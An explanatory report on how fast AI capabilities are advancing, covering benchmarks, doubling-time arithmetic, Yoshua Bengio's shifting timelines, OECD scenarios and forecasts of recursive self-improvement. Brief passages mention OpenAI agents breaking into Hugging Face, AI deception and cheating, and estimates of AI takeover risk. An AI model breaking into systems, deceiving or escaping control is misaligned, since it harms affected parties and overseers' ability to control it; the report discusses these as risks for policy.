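# How fast AI capabilities are advancing, and how soon they may exceed human abilities across tasks

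## What it means for AI to outpace human abilities, and how progress is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does tasks that require thought from people, such as answering questions, writing programs or describing photographs. Nearly all of today's leading systems use deep learning, in which developers feed examples to a large network of simple connected units and adjust the connections whenever the output is wrong. People disagree about how quickly these systems are gaining on humans and when they will overtake them across most kinds of work. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and a pioneer of deep learning, thinks that progress has been faster than he and others expected and that AI could match people at most tasks within years. Some forecasters expect AI to take over its own development and surpass people almost at once, while others expect gradual change.

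### Level, rate and acceleration

People tend to confuse three quantities when they argue about the pace of AI progress. The level is what a system can do at a given date, the rate is how fast the level rises, and acceleration is any change in the rate. A system can improve quickly while still far below human ability, or stop improving after surpassing it.

In *The future of AI*, a talk to the European Systemic Risk Board, Bengio (2025) rated AI's current level of planning ability below that of humans. On the rate of progress, he noted that the length of task AI agents could finish was doubling every seven months. By extending that trend, he estimated that AI would reach human level within five years. This forecast assumes that the doubling rate holds, and does not require it to speed up.

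A quantity that doubles at regular intervals grows exponentially, and follows the formula

N(t) = N0 × 2^(t/d)

where N0 is the starting value, t the time since the start and d the doubling time. With d at seven months, five years contain about 8.6 doublings, and N grows roughly 380-fold. If d were four months, the same five years would contain 15 doublings and N would grow about 33,000-fold. If d were a year, N would grow 32-fold. A modest disagreement about the doubling time, or about whether it will stay put, thus becomes an enormous one about where AI will stand in 2030.

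On an ordinary graph, an exponential curve looks flat for a long while and then seems to shoot upward, even though its doubling time is constant. Forecasters therefore prefer a logarithmic axis, on which each equal step up multiplies the quantity by the same factor (1, 10, 100 and so on). Exponential growth then appears as a straight line, which bends upward only if the doubling time shortens. When forecasters ask whether progress has sped up, they usually mean whether the line has bent upward, not whether yearly gains have grown, since steady exponential growth also produces larger gains each year.

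Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. 60% said progress in the area they had worked in longest had been faster in the second half of their time there, and 17% said it had been faster in the first half. But progress would probably feel faster in the second half even if the field's doubling time were constant.

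Doubling also makes small percentages more significant than they look. Suppose AI does 2% of some kind of work this year and 4% next year. That rise looks trivial beside one from 10% to 20%, but each is a single doubling, and a share that doubles every year grows from 2% to 64% in five years. This growth cannot continue because no share can exceed 100%, so modellers often use an S-shaped curve instead. On the standard version of that curve, the odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) grow exponentially. Going from 2% to 4% multiplies the odds by 2.0, from 10% to 20% by 2.3, and from 90% to 95% by 2.1. By this measure, the last few percentage points can represent as much progress as the first few.

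### The finish lines

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the best-known threshold for AI progress, and also the most loosely defined. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a 2026 Google DeepMind paper, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues trace the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and to Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, who coined it independently in 2001. Bengio defines AGI as human level or better on all cognitive tasks, which leaves open which humans to compare AI with. Burnell and colleagues would use a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, and compare AI with them separately on each of ten mental faculties. People use "human level" both for a system above the median on all ten, which would match at least half of that sample in each faculty, and for one at the 99th percentile on all ten, which would match almost anyone in it.

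Surveys of AI researchers use the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which Grace and colleagues define as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This definition includes physical work, which most definitions of AGI leave out, and requires machines to cost less than human workers. It concerns feasibility, not adoption. The same survey asked separately about the full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The two events sound nearly the same, but the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116. Grace and colleagues do not know why the forecasts differ by about seventy years, but the difference may be a framing effect caused by the wording of the questions.

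The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has mostly replaced the term AGI with narrower milestones. The first is the Automated Coder, which the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The next is the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), reached when a lab would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. A SAR needs what the group calls research taste, the judgement to choose good experiments and learn from the results. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) requires this taste to equal that of a research staff in which everyone is as good as the lab's top researcher.

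The later milestones go beyond AI research. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats the leading human specialists in almost every kind of mental work. To qualify, a system must be able to automate 95% of remote-work jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. The charts in the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) use "AGI" to mean TED-AI. Superintelligence is a later milestone. Bengio uses the word for AI superior to all humans, while the AI Futures Project requires the AI's lead over the best humans to be twice their lead over the median professional.

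A system can pass one of these thresholds and miss another because AI abilities are jagged, far above people at some tasks and below them at others. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collected short questions that people find easy and that at least one leading model had got wrong. One task is to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. Across 18 models, accuracy was 98% on mathematical and rule-following questions and 83% on visual ones. People did better on the visual questions, with 84% against 76% on the mathematical and rule-following ones. (People answered a larger set of questions than the models, so the study shows which type each group did better on, but the two groups' scores can't be compared directly.) Errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction, made up 73% of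 the models' wrong answers.

Suppose an AI with this profile kept improving at code and experiment design until a lab preferred it to its own researchers. It could count as a SAR, since AI research consists largely of text, code and numbers. It would not qualify as TED-AI if it still read medical scans or engineering drawings worse than specialists do, or as HLMI if machines still could not wire a house.

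*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) measures AI against a well-educated adult. It tests ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human cognition that psychologists derived from a century of test results. Each ability counts for 10% of the score, and 100% is AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and its GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 4 points out of 10 for visual processing, and none for storing new long-term memories. The test leaves out physical skill and economic value, so a score of 100% would not amount to HLMI.

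*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticizes the averaging because strength in one domain can hide a complete lack of ability in another. A system with perfect scores in nine domains and no ability to form lasting memories would score 90%, though it could hardly do a job that takes months to learn. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, would give it zero. Burnell and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping the faculties separate, but this leaves no single number to plot. Another limitation is that two scores give only an average rate of progress, and at least three are needed to show acceleration.

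### Benchmarks and their ceilings

Most evidence about AI progress comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems with each other and with people. Comparing AI with people requires a human baseline, the score that a specified group of people achieves on the same tasks under the same conditions. For *Humanity's First Exam*, four people tried each candidate question with pen and paper, without calculators, web search or AI. The researchers dropped some questions, including any that fewer than three of the four got right, and people averaged 91% on the rest. The "human level" score would have been different if the panel had been made up of specialists or tired volunteers.

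The scoring rule matters just as much. The five best models in that test answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues counted a success only if a model was right on four tries at each of four versions of a question, the average fell to 86%. If every answer had an independent 98% chance of being right, a model would get all sixteen right only 72% of the time. The actual fall was smaller, partly because some failures cluster on particular questions. Small differences in accuracy become large under the stricter rule. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 trailed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra by 7 percentage points on single tries and by 29 under the stricter rule.

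A benchmark becomes uninformative when top models score near its ceiling. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the top models score close to the highest level yet seen and chance could explain the differences between them. To measure this, they divide the gap between the scores of the first- and fifth-ranked models by the error expected from a limited number of questions. If that ratio is R, the saturation index is exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the gap shrinks to zero. They discount large tests, treating 10,000 questions as if they were 100. On such a test, scores of 95% for the first model and 90% for the fifth give an index of 0.16, while 95% and 94% give 0.91. Of the 60 language benchmarks they examined, 29 had an index of at least 0.7.

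Saturation, where a benchmark no longer separates the leading models, is different from reaching human level. The leading models can all beat the human baseline and still differ measurably, or they can all be stuck at a similar low score. The last few points on a benchmark also don't always measure ability. Akhtar and colleagues cite SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, where OpenAI found that many of the tasks models kept failing had checks that rejected correct solutions. Scores that level off near the top of a benchmark are therefore poor evidence that progress has slowed.

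Test scores can also overstate what AI systems can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment chaired by Bengio, describes an "evaluation gap" in which systems often do better in tests than in real use, because tests leave out much of the messiness of real work and because some models have seen the questions during training. Researchers have tried to get around the ceiling with measures that have no maximum score. The two most relevant here are the time horizon, which is the length of task (in human expert time) that an AI has a stated chance of completing, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale.

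### What goes into progress

The main inputs to AI progress are computation, algorithms and data. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 arithmetic operations in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Better algorithms achieve the same ability with fewer operations, so forecasters multiply computation by algorithmic efficiency to get effective compute. A lab that uses ten times the computation with algorithms three times as efficient has thirty times the effective compute. Data is harder to put on the same scale. The AI Futures Project also counts the labour of the researchers who find better algorithms. The argument about AI speeding up its own development is largely about what happens when AI supplies that labour.

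Developers use computation at several stages. In pretraining, a model learns general patterns from billions or trillions of examples, over weeks or months and on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the developer rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones, sometimes using tasks such as mathematics and code where a computer can check the answer. At the last stage, when the model is in use, a "reasoning" model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and more computation can improve the result. Until about 2025, most gains came from larger training runs. Since then, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, more of them have come from the later stages.

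More thinking time can improve AI performance on some tasks much more than on others. When Kelly and colleagues turned Google's Gemini 4 Carbon down from high to low effort, its rate of consistent success fell from 98% to 55% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 70% to 67% on visual questions. Because computation during use can affect performance, the size of a training run is a less reliable guide to what a system can do, and the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* now displays the Epoch Capabilities Index by default instead of effective compute.

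### Leading systems in December 2026

The leading systems, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, converse fluently in many languages, write and debug software, and work as agents that use tools to pursue a goal over many steps. They have already passed some of the limits listed in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose evidence ends in late 2025. Most experts then agreed that AI could not solve mathematical problems that need novel insight. Since then, as Kelly and colleagues note, AI has helped make computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. *HumanSightBench* (2026) found that current models are still consistently weak at visual skills that are easy for people, such as reading text in images, counting and tracking, which it tested with 2,876 questions. On *Humanity's First Exam*, the most reliable model, GPT-6.2 Astra,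 was right every time on 92% of the question groups.

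## Bengio's view that AI is moving faster than expected

Bengio has worked on neural networks since the 1980s, and he shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. For most of that career he thought human-level AI was too distant to worry about. He changed his mind in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and has often spoken about the pace of AI since. He has sometimes given forecasts with dates, and at other times has said only that human-level AI might come soon and that governments should prepare in case it does.

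### How his estimate changed

In July 2023, Bengio told a US Senate subcommittee that he had once expected AI "comparable to or stronger than humans on most cognitive tasks" to take between a few decades and a century. He now thought it might take between a few years and a couple of decades (*Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, 2023). In a blog post soon afterwards, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he gave his old estimate as "decades to centuries" and his new one as "5 to 20 years with 90% confidence".

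Both versions of Bengio's old estimate are recollections from 2023, and they differ on whether the upper limit was one century or several. His new estimate is precise enough to check. It puts the arrival of human-level AI between about 2028 and 2043, with a 10% chance that it comes earlier, later or never.

In September 2025, Bengio gave the European Systemic Risk Board an estimate of human-level AI within five years, which appears to move his forecast to an earlier date. He used the same figure in *Frontier AI Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, his slides for a committee of California's Assembly. In both talks, he based the estimate on a task-length curve from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and an arrow on the slide led directly from the curve to the conclusion. He was more careful in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, a talk from the same year, where he prefaced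 the extrapolation with "nobody has a crystal ball" and added that the curve covers only "a particular family of tasks".

Five years from 2025 is 2030, near the early end of his 2023 range. Bengio did not say how he would spread his 90% across those fifteen years, but an even spread would give only about a 12% chance of human-level AI arriving between 2028 and 2030. So if the slides give his own forecast, his timeline shortened considerably in two years. His spoken caveats suggest that he was describing what would happen if the curve holds, which is a weaker claim.

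Business Today's *Human-Level AI In Just 5 Years?* (2026) reports that Bengio gave a range at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, from AI doing most human tasks within five years to progress running into limits that nobody has seen yet. The day before, Business Today (2026) had reported his view that people must plan for scenarios in which AI reaches human-level intelligence. In a panel discussion that week, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Next Phase of Intelligence* (2026), he gave no date and spoke of what would follow "if the capabilities of AI continue to grow". The phrase "advancing faster than expected" comes from the Forum's own description of that panel, in the World Economic Forum's *Next Phase of Intelligence* (2026).

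By the autumn of 2026, Bengio was talking about control of AI. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, *AI Is at a Turning Point*, his essay for TIME (Bengio, 2026), called recent cybersecurity incidents "a real-world preview" of losing control of AI. A week later he told the news agency AFP that "people like me have been expecting this for a long time". The published interview, *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (The Korea Times, 2026), contains no date for human-level AI. On pace, he said that "society needs time" to build institutions and treaties. In November, CBS News ran an interview with him under the headline *We're racing towards huge dangers* (CBS News).

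Bengio had long expected trouble with controlling AI, but the speed of progress surprised him. The surprises he describes date from 2022 to 2024.

### What surprised him

When ChatGPT came out, Bengio looked for its failures and found, for example, that some unusual questions produced incoherent answers. Within a month or two, he was more impressed by how well it did on everything else. The best systems had largely mastered language. They could pass for human in a text conversation often enough to meet, at least statistically, the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950. Bengio called this "completely unexpected, for me and many others". GPT-4, released in March 2023, showed obvious progress at slow, deliberate reasoning, which psychologists call system 2.

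The cause also surprised Bengio. As far as he could tell, OpenAI had probably kept the same basic design and used more computation, longer training and more or better data. He had argued in his papers that system 2 needed ingredients that neural networks lacked, and for over two years he had been working on a training method that might supply them. If scale was already closing part of the gap and his method might close the rest, "decades to centuries" was too long. His 2023 forecast therefore depended partly on his hopes for his own unfinished research, which outsiders could hardly assess.

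Reasoning models surprised Bengio again in 2024. He said in 2025 that OpenAI's o1 and o3 had broken through barriers in reasoning, programming and abstraction that he and others had thought were "still many years into the future". He listed these models again among the major advances of 2025 in another essay for TIME, *With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2025).

This second surprise is harder to interpret, because Bengio had partly predicted it. In his Senate testimony, he reported that Hinton thought researchers probably already had all the ingredients for human-level AI, while Bengio and LeCun thought some aspects of reasoning were still missing. But he added that researchers "could be close to a breakthrough on these missing pieces". Reasoning models provided that breakthrough the next year. His 2023 range already allowed for such a breakthrough, so reasoning models are a weaker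 argument for shortening the range than his later remarks suggest.

ChatGPT and the reasoning models also support different predictions. ChatGPT showed that more computation could take a known method further than experts had thought. If computation is the main driver of progress, future progress depends on how much of it developers can buy. The reasoning models showed that researchers could find a missing piece sooner than expected. If progress depends on such discoveries, it is much harder to extrapolate, since nobody knows how many pieces are missing.

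Bengio expects AI to go beyond human level because of its hardware, an argument he takes from Hinton. People share knowledge through speech at about 39 bits per second, while computers can exchange what they have learned many orders of magnitude faster. Thousands of copies of a system can therefore each study different material and pool the results. ChatGPT was trained within months on a large part of the internet's text, which Bengio estimated would take a person tens of thousands of lifetimes to read. An AI built on the same principles as human intelligence would therefore be superhuman almost from the start. This argument doesn't depend on AI doing AI research, though Bengio thinks that could also happen.

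### Testing the argument

Put together, his statements make an argument of four steps:

1. Experts, Bengio included, have expected progress to be slower than it was.
2. The measured trends are steep.
3. Nobody knows of a barrier that will stop them.
4. Human-level AI within years is therefore plausible enough that societies should prepare for it.

A forecaster can be surprised because AI was more capable than they thought or because it was improving faster than they thought. Suppose someone places AI at 20 on a scale where 100 is human level, and expects it to gain 2 points a year. They will expect to wait 40 years for human-level AI. If they then learn that AI is really at 60, the wait falls to 20 years at the same rate. If they learn instead that AI is at 20 but gains 8 points a year, the wait falls to 10 years. ChatGPT could have been either kind of surprise, because it showed that the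 old estimate was wrong but not how fast AI would improve afterward.

Several surprises in the same direction are better evidence than one, because an unbiased forecaster should be disappointed about as often as impressed. But people remember breakthroughs more easily than expected breakthroughs that never came, so the record looks more one-sided than it was. Forecasters can also count the same surprise twice. Bengio cut his estimate in 2023 because of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so only later developments can justify cutting it again.

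Bengio warns about bias in this debate, including his own. Changing his mind went against his interests because it meant questioning the value of his life's work, which he writes was painful. That is a good reason to think he is sincere, but it has less bearing on whether his estimate of 5 to 20 years is right.

Bengio relies on METR's curve because it measures planning, which he considers the biggest remaining gap between AI and people. He also shows rising scores on many other tests, which don't depend on METR. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), collects several of these results. On PhD-level science questions, AI went from barely better than guessing in 2023 to beating human experts. In a test of precisely specified computer tasks from 44 occupations,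 expert graders rated the leading system's work at least as good as a human professional's 47.6% of the time.

The trends are steep on many measures, but they don't by themselves show when AI will reach "human level". A curve of task lengths has no natural point that marks human level, so someone has to choose one, and the date depends on the choice. The curve also leaves out abilities that the tasks don't test. In his slides, Bengio lists bodily control as a remaining gap but sets it aside because an AI doesn't need a body to do major harm. That is reasonable in an argument about danger, but it means his "human level" leaves out a large share of human work.

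One step in Bengio's argument is that there is no known barrier to human-level AI, which he tends to assume more than argue for. He lists three gaps: reasoning, which he says has improved a lot over the past year; planning, which he says is improving exponentially; and robotics, which he treats as inessential. Other researchers think they already see a barrier. LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, told a Davos audience in January 2026 that "we're never going to get to human-level intelligence by training LLMs", the large language models behind today's chatbots. He said AI needs to learn from the real world, and his new company hopes to teach it with video (Fortune, 2026).

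LeCun objects to the method more than the date. In 2023, Bengio counted him among those who thought human-level AI could be a few years to a couple of decades away, and researchers could switch to a better method within that time. In the same Fortune article, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said human-level AI was "five to 10 years" away, which also overlaps with Bengio's range.

Two of the researchers on Bengio's Davos panel named other gaps. Yejin Choi pointed out that developers train a model once and then release it, so it doesn't learn while in use, whereas people learn from birth onward. Eric Xing suggested asking a video model to show a full turn around a room. The last view may not match the first, because the model can't keep track of a scene for long. Xing also thought current systems were "very far" from being curious enough to seek out knowledge unprompted.

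These are real weaknesses, but it isn't clear that they are barriers. In 2023 Bengio and LeCun would have included reasoning among them, and a year later developers had substantially improved it. That doesn't show that the other weaknesses will shrink too. Limits also often become visible only when a technology reaches them, so the absence of a known barrier is weak evidence that none exists. Bengio seems to accept this, since the slow end of his Davos range depends on limits that nobody has seen.

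### Forecast or precaution

The last step in Bengio's argument, that societies should prepare, needs much less support than a forecast. Bengio illustrates this with two physicists in 1939. Enrico Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at 10% and thought it was conservative to play down the possibility, while Leo Szilard thought it was conservative to assume it would happen and take precautions. Bengio thinks scientists should avoid claims they can't support, but decision-makers have to act before the evidence is complete.

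Most of what Bengio says about pace concerns what could happen. His 90% range from 2023 is a forecast, his five-year figure from 2025 is an extrapolation with conditions, and his Davos range describes possibilities. In the California slides, he combines "extreme severity" with "unknown likelihood" and concludes that the precautionary principle applies. He told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in April 2026 that "even a 1% chance of something going really, really bad" was unacceptable to him. The 1% refers to the chance of catastrophe, not to when human-level AI will arrive.

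Dates still matter to the argument because preparation takes time. Bengio told the Senate that arrival within five years would be "particularly worrisome", since scientists, regulators and international bodies would probably need much longer to prepare. If they need ten years, and his 90% probability is spread evenly over 2028 to 2043, there is a 30% chance that human-level AI arrives by 2033, before they are ready. A government could accept that reasoning and still think that human-level AI will most likely take until 2035 or later.

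The weakness of such an argument is that it holds almost regardless of how fast AI is advancing. If a 1% chance is enough to justify precaution, evidence that progress has slowed by half would change little. Precaution also has drawbacks. Bengio told California's legislators that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma", because early measures based on thin evidence may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, while waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared. The principle alone can't determine how much to spend on preparing for 2030 and how much for 2040, because that requires an estimate of the odds.

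People can also worry about AI without expecting it to reach human level soon, or at all. The historian Yuval Noah Harari told the Davos panel that asking when AI will match human intelligence is like asking when aeroplanes will be like birds. In his view, the simple algorithms that choose what people see on social media had done great damage within ten years, and an AI that could only handle money might do more. Bengio agreed that AI is quite different from people. If Harari is right, there is more reason to prepare than Bengio's timeline alone provides, and "human level" is a poor marker for when the danger begins.

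### The reports he chairs

At a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, thirty countries agreed to create the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. They modelled it on the IPCC, the United Nations panel that summarises climate science. The report is meant to inform policymakers about the evidence, and its language about the future is more cautious than that of Bengio's slides.

The first Key Update, a short supplement between the yearly editions, appeared in October 2025, about six weeks after Bengio's talk to the European Systemic Risk Board. Bengio and his co-writers reported that AI had kept improving at mathematics, coding and expert-level science questions. They attributed these gains more to training models to reason and to using more computation when models are run than to making models larger. They also said AI's abilities were still uneven across tasks.

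The International AI Safety Report 2026 treats three paths to 2030 as plausible. Progress could slow or level off, for instance because developers run short of data or energy; continue at its recent rate; or accelerate dramatically, for instance if AI began to speed up AI research. At the launch, Bengio told Transformer (*Yoshua Bengio*, 2026) that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", but he was talking about behaviour such as deception and cheating, not the pace of progress.

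The range Bengio gave at Davos, a few weeks before the 2026 report came out, is close to the report's. The main difference is that he put a timeframe, five years, on the fast end. The 2025 slides are the exception, because they show only what happens if one trend continues. A report that many experts must agree on will naturally be more cautious than its chair's own views, so the gap is not much evidence that he is wrong. But it would be a mistake to cite the report as support for human-level AI by 2030, because it also treats a slowdown as plausible.

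### The OECD's four scenarios for 2030

The OECD working paper by Hobbs and colleagues contributed to the 2026 report's view of the future, according to *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, the OECD web page that introduces the paper. Hobbs and colleagues also thank Bengio and several of the report's writers for their help. The two documents therefore agree partly because they share sources and people. The working paper does not represent the OECD's official position.

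Hobbs and colleagues interviewed experts, reviewed the research up to October 2025 and extended existing trends. They start from nine scales of ability, such as language, creativity and physical manipulation, where level 5 is equivalent to a human. The best systems of late 2024 were at level 2 or 3 on all nine. Hobbs and colleagues describe four ways AI could develop from there.

| Scenario | What AI could do by 2030 | What people would still do |
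|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly do a range of tasks that take people hours, but with unreliable results and invented facts | Write detailed prompts, supply the context and review the work |
| Progress slows | Do well-defined tasks that take people hours or days, use a computer and the web, and handle simple dealings with others for a user | Define each task clearly, give detailed guidance and check important decisions |
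| Progress continues | Do many professional tasks on a computer that might take a person a month, but still struggle to learn continually and to cope with complex real-world settings | Set the general direction and the limits |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive tasks and revise its own broad goals as circumstances change, while robots do complex jobs in many industries but mostly still lag behind people | Work with AI where necessary |

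Bengio's extrapolation doesn't fit neatly into this table. He projects human-level AI by 2030 if the current trend continues, with task length doubling every seven months. Hobbs and colleagues cite the same doubling time, but in their continued-progress scenario AI does month-long tasks on a computer while people still set the direction. AI becomes as capable as people only in their fourth scenario, where progress accelerates, and artificial general intelligence and superintelligence are variants of that scenario. Much of the disagreement about 2030 is therefore over what counts as human level, which people can dispute even when they accept the same trend.

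AI progress could stall because "scaling laws", the regular improvement of models with more computation and data, are patterns in past results and aren't guaranteed to hold. Some researchers think today's systems mostly memorise their training data and fill in between examples, and that their huge store of knowledge hides how poorly they reason. If so, performance could hit a ceiling that would be expensive to raise with more computation. Hobbs and colleagues cite several studies as evidence against this view. In these studies, models formed abstract concepts and combined them in new ways, though the same models still did badly on some systematic reasoning outside their training data. Progress would truly stall only if researchers also failed to find any new idea as important as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

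Diminishing returns alone would be enough to slow AI progress. Researchers may already have found the easiest improvements to algorithms. Reasoning training, which produced many recent gains, also seems to carry over to other kinds of tasks less well than pretraining does.

The evidence for continued progress is the record so far. The computation used to train leading models has more than quadrupled each year since 2010. From 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given result about every eight months, a gain of about 2.8 times a year. Multiplying the two rates gives growth in effective compute of at least elevenfold a year. Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that developers could keep expanding their training runs at the current pace until about 2030, if they can get enough power and money.

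Acceleration depends mostly on whether AI can help build better AI. The evidence on this was mixed as of 2025. In trials at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, programmers with AI assistants finished 26% more tasks. In another trial, AI tools slowed experienced developers by about 20%, even though they believed the tools had made them faster. A breakthrough in continual learning or in algorithms could also speed up progress, but extrapolation can't account for it in advance.

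Hobbs and colleagues give no probabilities, and the experts they consulted had little confidence that they could predict the pace of progress. When they call all four scenarios plausible, they mean that the evidence doesn't rule any of them out, not that each has a 25% chance. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* similarly describes five scenarios, which it groups by whether progress by 2030 has slowed, continued or taken off. In the slow group, AI outperforms people at only a minority of cognitive tasks.

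After more than a year of progress since the October 2025 cut-off, the stalling scenario looks out of date, at least for software. In that scenario, AI in 2030 does tasks that take people hours. In 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin notes that models already complete software tasks that would take a professional a full day, and are improving faster than researchers can measure. A full day is within the range that the slowing scenario gives for 2030. Progress could still stall, but now at a higher level than Hobbs and colleagues described. Wiblin also went through the 2026 evidence of acceleration point by point, including AI's breakthroughs in mathematics and its growing share of Anthropic's code, and found it impressive but less decisive than it first looks.

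## The view that AI will speed up its own development and soon overtake people

Bengio's argument for human-level AI within years assumes only that existing trends continue. Other forecasters expect faster progress because they think AI will soon do most AI research. At present, a lab's progress depends partly on how many good researchers it can hire. Once AI does the research, progress would depend on how many AI researchers the lab's chips can run, and every improvement would make those researchers better or cheaper to run. AI could then go from matching people to far exceeding them within months. Forecasters call that period a takeoff or an intelligence explosion. They call the process behind it recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI and each improvement makes the next one come faster.

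### Who expects it, and when

The most detailed forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and Eli Lifland. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, from November 2026, forecasts that an AI able to replace a lab's whole research staff, called a SAR, will probably arrive in 2027. It gives a 35% to 65% chance that an AI that matches or beats top experts at nearly all mental work, called TED-AI, will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development. A one-in-five chance of a serious slowdown would lower a 50% forecast to about 40%.

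Paul Christiano, who helped introduce the training method that made modern chatbots possible, once wrote an essay arguing for a slow takeoff. According to the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano now thinks there is a 1 in 3 chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year unless development slows. In a Toronto lecture the same month, Christiano said that recursive self-improvement "could cause rapid acceleration" and that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years (BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, 2026).

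Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, gave a similar date in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). She wrote that if the recent acceleration compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". Extrapolating a trend is a weaker claim than forecasting that it will hold. Patel himself would have said earlier in 2026 that superintelligence was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he estimated that AI would be as good as the best human AI researchers in a couple of years at most, and at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030.

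All of these statements date from November 2026, and several respond to the same document, METR's assessment that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, so they are not independent. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thought the forecasters were moving in the right direction but that some were overreacting. He put the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but without a slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

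The heads of AI companies were early to give short timelines. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario of how AI might develop, noted that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. Anthropic has been the most specific, forecasting what it calls "powerful AI" by early 2027. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gave that forecast about a 6% chance of coming true.

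Company leaders have a commercial interest in optimism, but they also see models before the public does. Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) found that these leaders had recently been only slightly too optimistic. Someone can also forecast AGI by some date without expecting an intelligence explosion afterward. At a July 2025 workshop on AI that does AI research, experts disagreed about how likely a dramatic acceleration was, and some saw such AI as an ordinary extension of existing software tools (CSET's *When AI Builds AI*).

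### How the feedback loop works

Researchers at an AI lab think of a change, write code to test it, run the experiment on the lab's chips and interpret the result. If the change works, the lab gets more capable AI from the same amount of computation. When AI does this work, the gain also increases the lab's capacity for research, because the lab can run more copies of its model on the same chips or use a new model that is better at research. Either way, it does more research the following month and finds the next improvement sooner, which increases its capacity again.

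In the strong version of this view, called a "software-only singularity", AI speeds up its own development without more chips. Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who doubts that this will happen soon, described it in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). A lab has a fixed pool of computation and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. Better AIs use that pool far more efficiently to make still better AIs, and the process continues for many orders of magnitude before it stops. The lab might make ten years of progress in six months.

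AI can speed up its own development only so much while people still do part of the work. Suppose AI does 90% of a project almost instantly and people do the remaining 10% at their usual speed. The project finishes about ten times faster, and a faster AI would not raise the speedup above ten times. If people do only 1%, the limit is a hundred times. Forecasters therefore care a great deal about when a lab will no longer need people at all.

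That point is hard to define. *Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, 2026) counted AI research as fully automated once the leading company could fire its whole technical staff and lose less than 25% of its pace. A much earlier milestone is when AI can make progress unaided, however slowly. Cotra called her 25% threshold "pretty arbitrary" and warned that, for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the time they forecast.

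### Whether the loop speeds up or dies down

More research doesn't guarantee faster progress, because improvements usually get harder to find. Whether progress speeds up depends on the returns to research, which forecasters call r. Software efficiency is how much ability a lab gets from a given amount of computation, and r is the number of times it doubles when the total of all research done so far doubles. If r is above 1, doubling the research more than doubles efficiency, and progress accelerates without any new chips, but if r is below 1, progress slows down unless the lab adds more chips.

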